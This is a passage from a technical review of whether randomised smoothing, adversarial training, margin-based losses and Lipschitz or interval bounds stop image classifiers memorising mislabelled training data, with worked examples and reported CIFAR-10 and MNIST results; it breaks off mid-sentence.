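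Random labels also leave no correct majority to learn from, so the experiment cannot show whether noise suppresses wrong labels more than right ones. With the usual labels, Gao and colleagues found that accuracy on both training and test images fell as σ rose, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs. The gap between the two narrowed, which is consistent with less memorisation. But Gaussian noise makes correct labels harder to fit as well, so it protects against wrong labels only if the network stops fitting those first. This is likely when wrong labels are isolated, because correct labels have support from other images of the same class. Under pair flipping at 45%, the wrong labels have almost as much support as the correct ones.

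A useful test would be to mix a known share of wrong labels into the training set and plot, for each σ, how many of the right and wrong labels the network fits. Training one network per value of σ would be enough to show whether, at some σ, the network fits most of the right labels and fails to fit most of the wrong ones.

### Training on only some of the noisy copies

Gaussian augmentation normally uses every noisy copy, including those in which the noise has hidden whatever identified the class. The confidence-aware training of Jeong and colleagues drops some of these copies when the network is uncertain about an image. Their method, CAT-RS, works as follows for each training image:

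1. Make M noisy copies, usually four, and find the share p that the network classifies according to the given label.
2. Draw a number K from a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p. If K is 0, replace it with 1.
3. Apply the cross-entropy only to the K copies with the smallest losses.
4. If K equals M, search near each noisy copy for a change that moves the network's prediction furthest from a target, and train on the worst case found.

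The target in step 4 is a set of class probabilities from another smoothed classifier, which Jeong and colleagues train beforehand with plain Gaussian augmentation.

Step 3 resembles the way Co-teaching selects images with small losses, except that it chooses among copies of one image and never discards the image. If an airplane is labelled "automobile", the network might give "automobile" probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 on the four copies. It classifies none of them as labelled, so K is 1. Gaussian augmentation would average the loss over all four copies, which gives 2.60. CAT-RS keeps only the last copy's loss but still divides by four, which gives 0.30. Each copy's loss pushes the "automobile" logit upwards with a strength of 1 minus the probability. The average push is 0.18 under CAT-RS, about a fifth of the 0.88 under Gaussian augmentation.

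A weaker push delays memorisation but may not prevent it. As soon as the network classifies one copy as "automobile", K can rise, which brings more copies into the loss and strengthens the push towards the wrong label. Once all four copies fit the label, step 4 also applies. If the other classifier has memorised the same wrong label, the target is "automobile" and training makes the error more robust. If it has not, the target is "airplane" and step 4 works against the wrong label. This would be a safeguard, but it depends on how well plain Gaussian augmentation resists memorisation.

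With clean CIFAR-10 labels at σ = 0.5, CAT-RS had an average certified radius of 0.757, compared with 0.525 for Gaussian augmentation, but its accuracy was lower, at 62.3% compared with 65.7%. At σ = 0.25, the radius rose from 0.424 to 0.562 at almost the same accuracy. Jeong and colleagues also tested images altered by fog, blur and other common corruptions, and mean accuracy was 70.1% with CAT-RS and 64.4% with Gaussian augmentation. Those images had correct labels, and the main experiments do not include wrong ones.

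The successor to this method starts with a classifier already trained on ordinary images. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, place a denoiser in front of it, meant to remove the Gaussian noise before classification. Under heavy noise, the denoiser sometimes adds false details that turn the image into one of another class. Training the classifier on that image with the original label would then teach it to misclassify.

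Jang and colleagues therefore fine-tune only on denoised copies that the classifier assigns to the given label, and repeat this selection at every training step. If no copy qualifies, they use the copy with the highest logit for the given label. They add a loss on adversarially altered copies, similar to step 4, only when all copies qualify.

An airplane that the denoiser has turned into an automobile, but which is still labelled "airplane", amounts to a mislabelled training image. The effect of the selection rule is therefore the closest thing in either paper to a test on wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, using all denoised copies in the cross-entropy instead of only the selected ones lowered the average certified radius from 0.784 to 0.726 but raised accuracy from 48.1% to 52.4%. Applying the adversarial loss to all images reduced accuracy to 11.2%, barely better than guessing. Training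 for robustness around images that do not show their labelled class can evidently greatly reduce accuracy.

This evidence is indirect because the denoiser's mistakes vary between copies, whereas a wrong label is the same on every copy. A network given several denoised copies of an airplane labelled "airplane" can learn from the good copies and reject the bad ones. If the given label is "automobile", the rule rejects the copies that the classifier correctly recognises as airplanes, and the fallback still trains on one of them with the wrong label.

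The main experiments of Jang and colleagues do not include mislabelled training sets either. Their starting classifier had already been trained on the published CIFAR-10 labels, so it could detect wrong labels added later because it had been trained on the right ones. A fair test would add the wrong labels before any training on CIFAR-10 and compare the method with the same pretrained classifier fine-tuned on all denoised copies.

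## Does adversarial training stop networks memorising wrong labels?

Adversarial training often stops a network memorising wrong labels that it would memorise under ordinary training, but it does not do so reliably. One common version can fit a training set whose labels are all random. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each image that most raises the loss and trains the network on the result, whereas Gaussian augmentation changes images at random. Adversarial training provides no guarantees about the network's predictions, but there is more evidence about its effect on learning from wrong labels than there is for certified training.

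### Why a wrong label is harder to fit under attack

The standard version, PGD training, takes its name from the attack it uses, projected gradient descent. It treats each training image as follows:

1. Work out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss on the given label.
2. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in that direction.
3. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from its original.
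4. Repeat these steps, typically until there have been ten rounds.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, with its label unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is ε = 8/255, which lets the attack change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

PGD training, like requiring a certified radius, rarely makes a wrong label impossible to fit. It can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, so the network can fit conflicting labels on two images only if the images differ by more than 16 levels in at least one pixel value, as two photographs nearly always do.

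The attack limits how the network can fit a wrong label. Suppose two airplane images differ by 60 levels in 20 of their pixel values and by 10 levels in all the others, and one is labelled "automobile". An ordinary linear classifier could separate them by adding up thousands of small differences. An attack that shifts every pixel value in both images by 8 levels turns each difference of 10 into a difference of 6 in the opposite direction, so only the 20 large differences remain useful. Hao and Zhang's linear models fitted label noise by putting weight on many features that vary little, and such an attack defeats that strategy.

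Correctly labelled neighbours also make a wrong label harder to fit, according to Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*. Suppose an airplane mislabelled as an automobile lies among correctly labelled airplanes. The attack alters each neighbour so that the network is more likely to classify it as an automobile, and the network then trains on the altered image as an airplane. These altered images occupy much of the space in which the network would otherwise form an "automobile" region.

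They illustrated this with 23 points in a plane, two of them mislabelled. An ordinary small network formed a separate region around each mislabelled point. Under adversarial training, the regions shrank as the number of attack steps rose from one to three, and disappeared at four. Each step was 0.02 long and the attack's limit was 0.08, so it needed four steps to reach the limit.

### How many wrong labels stay unfitted?

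Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10 to 40% of the labels wrong, both with and without adversarial training. After 100 epochs, the ordinary network had fitted the wrong labels as fully as the right ones, while the adversarially trained network had fitted a much smaller share of the wrong labels than of the right ones. They found the same pattern in networks with 10 to 34 layers.

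The gap was wider under pair flipping than under symmetric noise at the same rate. This is surprising, because pair flipping gives a wrong label much more support from similar images. However, the experiments stopped at 40% noise, and Zhen and colleagues used 45%. In groups of 20 similar images, wrong labels form a majority by chance about twice as often at 45% as at 40%.

The ordinary network's test accuracy rose and then fell, and it fell further at higher noise rates. The adversarially trained network's accuracy showed no clear decline. On MNIST, this network was about as accurate as when trained on clean labels, but on CIFAR-10 wrong labels still reduced its accuracy.

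Sanyal and colleagues found a much weaker effect. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 9,000, and trained one network normally and another adversarially. The ordinary network fitted every label. The adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 labels, of which 994 were random, so it fitted all but three of the roughly 51,000 untouched labels. But if the random labels came from all ten digits, about 8,100 were wrong, and the network had memorised nearly 88% of them. The two studies used different networks and training schedules, so the share of wrong labels left unfitted evidently depends on such details.

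Sanyal and colleagues also found genuine labelling errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary training fitted all the examples they show, while PGD training and another version of adversarial training fitted none of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they found the errors by inspecting the training images that the adversarially trained networks had misclassified. This method would miss any wrong labels those networks had fitted.

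### Rare images with correct labels

A network that refuses to fit unusual images will also reject some that have the right label. Sanyal and colleagues report the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained against attacks of increasing Euclidean length, all on the original labels:

| Attack radius | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 10 |
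| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 1,385 |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 6,985 |

The last column applies the error rates to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Most of the 6,985 rejected labels must be correct, because far fewer than 6,985 of the dataset's published labels are wrong.

Some of these errors fell on rare kinds of image. Sanyal and colleagues looked for pairs of training and test images that an adversarially trained network misclassified but an ordinary one got right. In the pairs they show, the two images look much alike but differ from the rest of their class. The adversarially trained network got the test image wrong because it had not memorised the training image, as the ordinary network had. The misclassified training images also had higher memorisation scores than average for their class.

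A simpler experiment used circles of various sizes in a plane, each assigned one of two classes. Ordinary training classified every circle correctly but left tiny margins around many of them. Adversarial training ignored the small circles and put larger margins around the big ones.

Rare images probably do not explain the whole loss of accuracy. Between radius 0 and radius 1.0, training and test accuracy fell by almost the same amount, 14.0 and 13.6 points. If the network had only stopped memorising isolated images, training accuracy should have fallen noticeably more, because most test images do not closely resemble a rare training image. The network seems to have become worse at the task in general, perhaps because keeping its predictions constant over such a large region is hard even for common images.

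Adversarial training can therefore improve accuracy only if the wrong labels would have reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by more than training on attacks does. This is plausible under noise as heavy as 45% pair flipping, which badly damaged ordinary training in Han and colleagues' experiments. There is much less to gain when 9% of labels are wrong, the rate that remains after a majority vote of three annotators. People also tend to mislabel unusual images, for which adversarial training has the most trouble telling a wrong label from a rare but correct one.

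### Counting attack steps to find wrong labels

Adversarially trained networks fit wrong labels poorly, so Zhu and colleagues proposed using attacks to detect those labels. They count the steps an attack takes to make the network's prediction differ from the given label. The count is 0 if the prediction differs before the attack starts, and the maximum (10 on CIFAR-10) if it still matches the label when the attack ends.

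They compared this count with the loss, which Co-teaching and similar methods use to select images. With 20% symmetric noise, many correctly and incorrectly labelled images had similar losses, while the step counts separated them better. With 40% pair-flipping noise, the two groups' losses overlapped heavily, but the step counts still distinguished them.

Part of this success does not depend on the attack, because a count of 0 means only that the prediction disagrees with the label, which a single pass through the network would also show. The attack adds information about images whose labels the network has fitted. Among these, a low count can mean either that the label is wrong or that the image is atypical. Zhu and colleagues found that correctly labelled images with low counts tended to be atypical, such as a deer against a confusing background or an oddly shaped 8. Discarding all images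 with low counts would remove these images along with the mislabelled ones.

The count does not measure the input margin either. Each step changes a pixel value by 0.007 and the limit is 0.031, so the attack can reach the limit in five steps. Any later steps only search within that limit. A count of 9 rather than 6 therefore means a successful change was harder to find, not that it was larger.

The method also depends on adversarial training. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the step at which a 20-step attack first succeeded on each image in three networks. In the ordinary network, the attack succeeded on most images at the first step. The first successes were spread over many steps in a network trained against attacks of the same size, and a network trained against attacks twice as large resisted all 20 steps on many images. Step counts would therefore hardly distinguish images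 in an ordinary network, whatever their labels.

Zhu and colleagues used the count to correct labels during training. If an image has a low count and a high loss, their algorithm replaces its label with the network's current prediction. They tested the resulting network as an automatic annotator for CIFAR-10 images that an attacker had altered. With 20% symmetric noise in the training labels, it labelled these images more accurately than a network given only PGD training. On unaltered images, an ordinary network trained with clean labels did better than either.

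### Smoothing only some of the boundaries

One way to reduce the loss of accuracy is to require less smoothness where the network needs a detailed boundary. Fatras, Damodaran and colleagues (2019) do this in *Wasserstein Adversarial Regularization for learning with label noise* by penalising changes in the network's predictions under attack by an amount that depends on which classes are involved.

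The Wasserstein distance measures the change as the lowest total penalty for turning one set of class probabilities into another. Suppose the penalty per unit of probability moved is 1 between "airplane" and "automobile" and 0.2 between "cat" and "dog". An attack that shifts a probability of 0.3 from "airplane" to "automobile" incurs a penalty of 0.3, while the same shift from "cat" to "dog" incurs 0.06. Training therefore smooths the boundary between airplanes and automobiles more strongly and leaves the network freer to draw a complicated one between cats and dogs.

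Fatras and colleagues report better accuracy than competing methods on five benchmark and real-world data sets. The result suggests that uniform smoothness is not the best defence against wrong labels. It also points to a difficulty with human errors, because annotators mostly confuse similar classes, and the boundaries between those classes may need both the most smoothing and the most detail.

### Some adversarial training can fit random labels

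Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) provide the strongest evidence that robustness does not prevent memorisation, in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They gave all the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and compared PGD training with TRADES, another widely used version of adversarial training. Both methods reached almost 100% training accuracy with true labels, even under attack. With random labels, PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES still reached nearly 100% on both unaltered and attacked training images.

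A network can memorise wrong labels and still resist attacks of up to 8 brightness levels on the mislabelled images. The attacks had only ten steps, so they may have missed some vulnerable points. Still, the result undermines any simple argument that a network with large margins around its training images cannot have memorised their labels.

PGD training computes the cross-entropy on the altered image, whereas TRADES computes it on the unaltered image and adds a penalty for the largest change in the predicted probabilities that the attack can cause. Suppose the network gives a mislabelled airplane a probability of 0.02 for "automobile" and an attack lowers this to 0.01. The loss in PGD training is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. In TRADES, the unaltered image contributes 3.9 to the loss, and with only two classes and the usual penalty weight of 6, the change in probabilities contributes about 0.02. TRADES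 therefore starts out much like ordinary training. In Dong and colleagues' experiment with random labels, its accuracy on unaltered images began to rise during the first 25 epochs, before its accuracy under attack did, which means the network memorised the labels first and made those predictions robust later.

PGD training cannot learn this way because it attacks every image from the start. Dong and colleagues blame unstable gradients for its failure to converge. A tiny change in the weights can make the attack produce an altered image up to 2ε away from the previous one, and the gradient may then point in a quite different direction. They proved a bound on the change in gradient that includes an extra term for this shift, and found that successive epochs of PGD training did push the weights in less consistent directions. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps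 or the attack size did not make PGD training converge.

They then mixed the two losses, starting with cross-entropy on unaltered images and gradually shifting all the weight to the loss on altered ones. Training on random labels converged with this schedule, even though the final objective was the same as in PGD training. That objective therefore does not rule out memorisation, and the network's earlier failure to memorise the labels came from the path it took through training.

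Dong and colleagues also varied the share of random labels. The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with that share until training stopped converging, so networks trained with PGD evidently memorised a good deal before that point. They also found that common measures of a network's complexity, including one that resembles the inverse of Bartlett and colleagues' normalised margin, are poor guides here. By some of these measures, adversarially trained networks could look simpler with random labels than with true ones.

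### What theory says about linear classifiers

The harm from memorising wrong labels depends on the setting. In 2021, Chen, Cao and Gu proved that an adversarially trained linear classifier can overfit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible risk, both on ordinary inputs and under moderate attacks. Their setting has many more dimensions than training examples, so the examples lie far apart. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, also from 2021, doesn't apply there because it requires enough data to put a mislabelled example near almost every new input.

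Zou, Frei and Gu proved a guarantee for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a single flat boundary. If the best halfspace has an error rate of OPT under attack, adversarial training with cross-entropy finds one with an error rate of the order of √OPT, under certain conditions on the data and for attacks of limited Euclidean length. For example, an OPT of 1% gives a bound of the order of 10%. OPT counts disagreements with the noisy labels as errors, so it is about 0.45 or more when 45% of labels are randomly wrong. The square root of 0.45 is 0.67, a higher error rate than random guessing between two classes would give. The guarantee is therefore useful only for light label noise, and it applies only to halfspaces, which are too rigid to draw a boundary around individual images.

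Neither theorem implies that adversarial training stops a deep network from memorising. Chen, Cao and Gu's result suggests that the classifier may instead memorise the wrong labels with little harm to its test performance.

### Adversarial training creates label noise of its own

Adversarial training gives an altered image the label of the original, even if the alteration has made that label less appropriate. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2022) treats this mismatch as label noise. If the true probability that an altered picture of an airplane is labelled "airplane" is 80%, training the network to label it "airplane" with certainty overstates that probability by 20 percentage points. Larger alterations cause larger mismatches, even in a data set with no labelling errors.

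They use this idea to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls late in training even though the training labels are clean. Dong, Xu and colleagues reached a similar explanation that does not depend on errors in the data set. They found no robust overfitting when the attacks were small. Two networks trained from different starting weights also had trouble with mostly the same images, so the difficulty seems to come from the data.

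If this explanation is right, methods for noisy labels should help adversarial training even when every label is correct. Dong, Xu and colleagues tried three such additions to PGD training on clean CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on test images under a ten-step attack:

| Training method | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 52.6% | 44.9% |
| With label smoothing | 53.7% | 48.9% |
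| With Co-teaching | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| With temporal ensembling | 55.8% | 54.8% |

Label smoothing replaces a fully confident target with a slightly less confident one. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it, which discourages sudden confidence on images whose predictions have long been uncertain. Co-teaching prevented most of the late decline, but its best accuracy was the lowest, which Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute to the training images it discards.

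*NoiLin* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) deliberately injected wrong labels to improve adversarial training. This need not contradict the evidence that wrong labels make networks vulnerable, because injected labels can behave differently from errors in a data set. If a new random 10% of the labels are replaced with wrong ones in each epoch, an image wrongly labelled in one epoch will usually have its original label in the next. Over many epochs, its average target is about 0.9 for the original label, with the rest spread over other classes, which is much the same as label smoothing. A fixed wrong label gives the network the same wrong target in every epoch, so the network can memorise it.

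### Is the benefit just early stopping?

Networks tend to fit right labels before wrong ones, so any method that slows training will leave more wrong labels unfitted at a given epoch. Zhu and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this simpler explanation of adversarial training's effect. Early in training, their ordinary network had also fitted fewer of the wrong labels than of the right ones. It fitted most of the remaining wrong labels after epoch 60, when the learning rate fell for the second time, and its test accuracy then declined. The adversarially trained network also kept fitting wrong labels, but more slowly. Stopping the ordinary network when its test accuracy peaked would have avoided much of the damage with far less computation, since each update in PGD training with ten attack steps takes about eleven times as much as an ordinary update.

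The decline in test accuracy can also return with longer adversarial training. When some CIFAR-10 training labels are wrong, accuracy on unaltered test images can peak and then fall by several points over 200 epochs. Sanyal and colleagues' MNIST network had already fitted nearly all the right labels and most of the wrong ones, so further training might have fitted the rest.

Slower training does not fully explain why PGD training failed to fit random labels, because changing the training settings did not help. This failure occurs only when images are attacked from the start of training. A better comparison would stop an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one when each has fitted the same share of correct labels, then count the wrong labels each has fitted. If the counts match, adversarial training has changed only how fast the network fits labels.

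Early stopping is also hard to interpret as evidence about wrong labels, because it can improve robustness even when no labels are wrong. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, showed this for neural networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 3, after removing doubtful examples from the images. They proved a similar result for linear regression with ridge regularisation, which penalises long weight vectors and has an effect like that of early stopping.

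Their proof splits the error in the learned weights into two parts. The parallel error lies along the direction that determines the correct answer, and the orthogonal error lies in irrelevant directions. Regularisation increases the parallel error but reduces the orthogonal error. Ordinary risk is the sum of the two squared errors. Under attacks of length ε in irrelevant directions, the risk is

A + (1 + ε²)B + √((8ε²/π) B(A + B)),

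where A is the squared parallel error and B the squared orthogonal error.

Suppose a model that fits its training data exactly has A = 0.25 and B = 0.25, while a regularised one has A = 0.35 and B = 0.16. The exact fit has the lower ordinary risk, 0.50 against 0.51. With ε = 0.4, its risk rises to 0.77 and the regularised model's to only 0.72. Fitting the data exactly made the model less robust even though every training value was correct. A late fall in robustness therefore does not prove that a network has begun to memorise wrong labels.

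### What carries over to certified training

Correctly labelled neighbours should also make wrong labels harder to memorise in certified training. Like adversarial training, it enlarges the region around each correctly fitted image, which leaves less room for a wrong label nearby. In both methods, success would depend on whether this effect occurs before the network has memorised the wrong labels.

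Zhen and colleagues' loss seems closer to TRADES than to PGD training in this respect. It adds a robustness term to cross-entropy, and with clean CIFAR-10 labels they switched that term on only after 100 epochs. A network trained on this schedule could memorise wrong labels and then enlarge the regions around them, as TRADES did with random labels. Starting the robustness term earlier might help, but under the MACER condition it would still not apply to any image whose label the network had not yet fitted. In PGD training, the attack applies to every image from the first epoch.

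An attack also searches the area around each image separately, whereas Zhen and colleagues' estimate of the radius uses the same noise sensitivity for all images with the same top two classes. If adversarial training resists memorisation because attacks find small irregularities around individual images, Zhen and colleagues' method may not share that advantage.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* links the two approaches more closely by training networks against attacks on the smoothed classifier, which can then be certified. Such an attack must average over noisy copies of the image. With one copy it was weaker than a plain attack on the base classifier, and it kept improving up to about 128 copies. Counting up to ten attack steps on a smoothed classifier would therefore need up to 1,280 noisy copies per image, far fewer than the 100,100 in Cohen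 and colleagues' certification procedure. Step counts could be a first check for wrong labels, with certified radii computed only for doubtful images, but both measures would probably also flag rare images.

The size and shape of the protected region also matter. Most of the experiments with wrong labels limited the change to each pixel value, whereas certified radii limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, so results for one kind of region may not hold for the other. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, which a certified radius of 1 does not cover, but that radius can cover changes of more than 8 levels to a few pixels.

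Sanyal and colleagues' figures for clean labels do use Euclidean length, and Zhen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result looks odd beside them. Adversarial training at radius 1.0 reached 81.6% accuracy with the original labels, while certified training reached 80.8% with 45% of the labels flipped. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. But if certified training had produced margins of similar size, the wrong labels would have barely lowered its accuracy. Its margins are at least as likely to have been much smaller, and only measuring the certified radii could settle the question.

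## Do networks built for large margins tolerate wrong labels better?

Some training methods enlarge margins without Gaussian noise or attacks, so they help show whether large margins alone protect a network. In the main experiment, networks trained this way tolerated random wrong labels better than ordinary networks. However, the form of the loss, rather than the margins, could explain that result. The evidence is stronger for methods that treat suspect labels differently from the rest.

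### A loss that enlarges the input margin

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, approximate the input margin by treating the network as linear near each image. If y is the given label and i another class, the estimated distance to the boundary between them is

d = (f_y − f_i) / ‖∇f_y − ∇f_i‖,

where f_y and f_i are the logits and the gradients ∇ measure how fast each logit changes with the pixel values. For a linear classifier the estimate is exact. Unlike Zhen and colleagues' estimate, it depends on how steep the network is at the image itself.

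The distance d is negative if the network prefers class i to the given label. The loss for that pair of classes is max(0, γ − d), where γ is a target distance. Elsayed and colleagues combine the losses for all rival classes and add a small cross-entropy term. They also apply the loss at hidden layers, using the layer's output in place of the image.

They tested it with symmetric noise at rates of 0% to 80%. On CIFAR-10, two versions of the loss were 4 to 10 points more accurate than cross-entropy. One measured distance by Euclidean length and the other by the largest change to any pixel value. With clean labels, all the methods reached about 90%, so the gain was specific to noisy labels. On MNIST with 80% noise, the Euclidean version reached 96.4% and cross-entropy 93.9%, but the largest-change version did slightly worse than cross-entropy. They did not test pair flipping.

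The case that input margins were responsible is weakened by two details. Networks trained for margins at all layers beat those trained for input margins alone in every test. Elsayed and colleagues also plotted the estimated distances only for a run on the full CIFAR-10 data, where the average distance for test images was about 100 with their loss and 70 with cross-entropy. Neither they nor Zhen and colleagues give margins for networks trained on wrong labels.

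### The form of the loss may explain the gain

On CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues set the target γ to between 5,000 and 20,000, far above the average distance of about 100. Almost no image can have reached it, so the loss for each pair of classes was in effect γ minus the distance d. They summed these losses over the nine rival classes.

This sum has the symmetry that Lemire Paquin and colleagues look for in a loss. When the loss is added up over all ten possible labels, each pair of classes contributes d once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the distances cancel and the total is 90γ whatever the network's output. Under symmetric noise, a loss with this property favours the same classifier as it would with true labels. The cancellation does not depend on how large the margins are.

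The added cross-entropy is not symmetric, so the argument is only approximate. Elsayed and colleagues also capped the loss to keep training stable, and the cap could also protect against wrong labels. Above the cap the loss is constant, so images that fit their labels very badly no longer affect the weights, much as under Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated loss.

Replacing d with the plain logit gap f_y − f_i could test this explanation, because it keeps the symmetry but no longer corrects for steepness. If accuracy on noisy labels stayed the same, input margins would not be the cause. A standard hinge loss, which asks for a margin between logits, was not among the four best methods on MNIST. But a hinge loss stops being symmetric once images reach its target margin, so this result does not show whether input margins are the cause.

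### A margin for every label includes the wrong ones

With a small target, the same loss can concentrate training on wrong labels. Suppose the target is 1, the network gives an airplane image a logit of 6 for "airplane" and 3 for "automobile", and the gradient of the gap has length 2. The image is about 1.5 from the boundary. If it is labelled "airplane", the penalty is zero. If it is labelled "automobile", d is −1.5 and the penalty is 2.5. Only the mislabelled image affects the weights, and it does so until the wrong label has a margin of 1.

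With a target of 10, the penalties are 8.5 and 11.5, but the two images push the boundary equally hard in opposite directions. If the network treats them alike, it predicts the more common label for both. If it can distinguish them, a larger margin around either one lowers the loss, including the mislabelled one.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, report results for LDAM, a loss that encourages a margin on every label. With 20% of the labels wrong, LDAM did worse than cross-entropy on all three of their image data sets: 59.6% against 65.2% on CIFAR-100, 56.6% against 57.4% on mini-ImageNet, and 55.5% against 56.2% on Food-101. LDAM was designed for data with rare classes, so it might also do worse than cross-entropy on these data sets with clean labels, but its margins did not make up for the wrong labels here.

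### Certificates from a Lipschitz bound

A bound on the Lipschitz constant turns a logit margin into a certified radius. Suppose the vector of logits moves by at most L for each unit of change in the input. One logit can rise while another falls, so the gap between them can change by up to √2·L per unit. If the logit margin is m, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

m / (√2·L).

For example, if a network's three layers stretch their inputs by factors of at most 2, 1.5 and 1, then L is at most 3. An image with a logit margin of 3 has a certified radius of 3/(1.41 × 3), or about 0.71. This certificate needs only one pass through the network and has no statistical error, but the true radius may be much larger.

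A Lipschitz bound does not by itself prevent memorisation. If two photographs are 5.5 apart and have conflicting labels, the logit gap can change by 7.8 between them at L = 1, which allows a margin of 3.9 for each label. With only two classes, the network can then give each photograph's label a probability of 98%, even though one of the labels is wrong.

A low Lipschitz constant does not imply large margins. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that the constant fell steadily as the share of random labels rose from 0 to 1. Random labels also shrink logit margins. If the constant fell from 3 to 1 while the logit margin fell from 6 to 0.5, the certified radius would drop from 1.41 to 0.35. Network size may also matter. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that bounds on the constant follow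 double descent, the pattern in which test error peaks and then falls again as networks grow. Comparisons of Lipschitz constants should therefore use networks of the same size.

Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, come closest to testing a Lipschitz-constrained network on wrong labels. They took a pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and replaced its last layer with two layers whose weights are random variables. They rescaled these weights to give the new layers a Lipschitz constant of about 1. The rest of the network had no such limit, so their method gives no certified radii.

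They swapped labels between look-alike images of different classes in two medical and two industrial data sets. With 15% of the labels wrong, these were the average accuracies:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 90.5% |
| Random weights, no Lipschitz bound | 90.7% |
| Random weights, Lipschitz bound | 91.2–91.3% |
| Standard transformer with a version of Co-teaching | 92.3% |

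The bound added about half a point, but results varied by 2 to 3 points across data sets and runs, so this is no real evidence of a benefit.

### Certificates from interval bounds

Interval bound propagation certifies a network against changes of up to ε in every pixel value. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how the method computes a range for each value in the network, layer by layer, and ends with a lower bound on the gap between the given label's logit and each other logit. For example, a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ outputs 0.7 for inputs of 0.5 and 0.3. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the output can change by up to (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.4 and 1.0.

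Training with interval bound propagation minimises an upper bound on the loss over all allowed changes to an image, as *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) explains. It does this for every image, whether or not the network has fitted its label, so it resembles PGD training more than MACER. One might therefore expect it to resist fitting wrong labels, and also the correct labels of many rare images.

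Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a network on wrong labels using either interval bounds or a Lipschitz bound from input to output. In 2021, *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* described using bound propagation on noisy labels as uninvestigated but promising, and its own experiment still seems to be the only one to try it.

### More smoothness where labels are doubtful

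Cao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization*, vary the strength of a smoothness penalty between groups of images, usually classes. They do this because mislabelled and rare images both tend to have high losses, which makes it hard to reweight the data correctly: mislabelled images should get less weight and rare ones more. Cao and colleagues argue that both benefit from a smoother network, so the penalty can be applied without telling them apart.

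Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on part of the data, and measure its error rate I for each class on the rest.
2. Give each class a penalty weight proportional to I^0.6/q^0.4, where q is the share of images in that class.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with the penalty on the steepness of the loss at each layer.

The exponents were derived for a one-dimensional problem, and the exact formula mattered little for deep networks. If one class has four times the error rate of another and a tenth as many images, its penalty is 5.8 times as strong.

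They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by exchanging 40% of the labels between cats and dogs, and between trucks and automobiles:

| Training method | Accuracy on the four noisy classes | Accuracy on the six clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.6% | 93.6% |
| Co-teaching | 64.7% | 89.1% |
| Same penalty for all classes, tuned | 75.3% | 94.1% |
| Same penalty for all classes, strong | 77.5% | 92.3% |
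| Penalty varied by class | 80.7% | 94.5% |

Even a uniform penalty helped, which supports the general idea behind certified training. But the strong uniform penalty reduced accuracy on the clean classes, while the varied penalty improved accuracy on both groups. Fatras and colleagues also improved their results with selective smoothing, though they varied it by pairs of classes.

The advantage over filtering was larger when the noisy classes were also rare. When each noisy class had a tenth as many images as each clean one, accuracy on the noisy classes was 63.5% with the varied penalty, 52.9% with cross-entropy and 30.2% with Co-teaching. Cao and colleagues found that only 19.2% of the images discarded by another filtering method had wrong labels.

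They did not measure margins, and their penalty does not necessarily enlarge them. The penalty is on the steepness of the loss, not the steepness of the logits, and the loss is nearly flat wherever the network is confident. A network can therefore lower the penalty on a memorised wrong label by becoming more confident in it.

### Using margins to find wrong labels

A small margin can also be a reason to distrust a label. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compute the logit margin of an image's given label after each epoch and average it over training. An airplane labelled "automobile" pushes the network towards "automobile", but correctly labelled airplanes push it towards "airplane", so the margin of the wrong label stays low or negative for much of training. Averaging is necessary because the margins of a correctly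 and an incorrectly labelled image can cross several times during training.

To decide which averages are too low, they add an eleventh class to CIFAR-10 and move a random eleventh of the images into it. These labels are all wrong, so the network can fit them only by memorising them. Pleiss and colleagues stop training before the learning rate first drops and remove every image whose average margin is below the 99th percentile for the fake class. They repeat this with a different set of fake labels to check the images used the first time. Finally they train an ordinary network on what is left:

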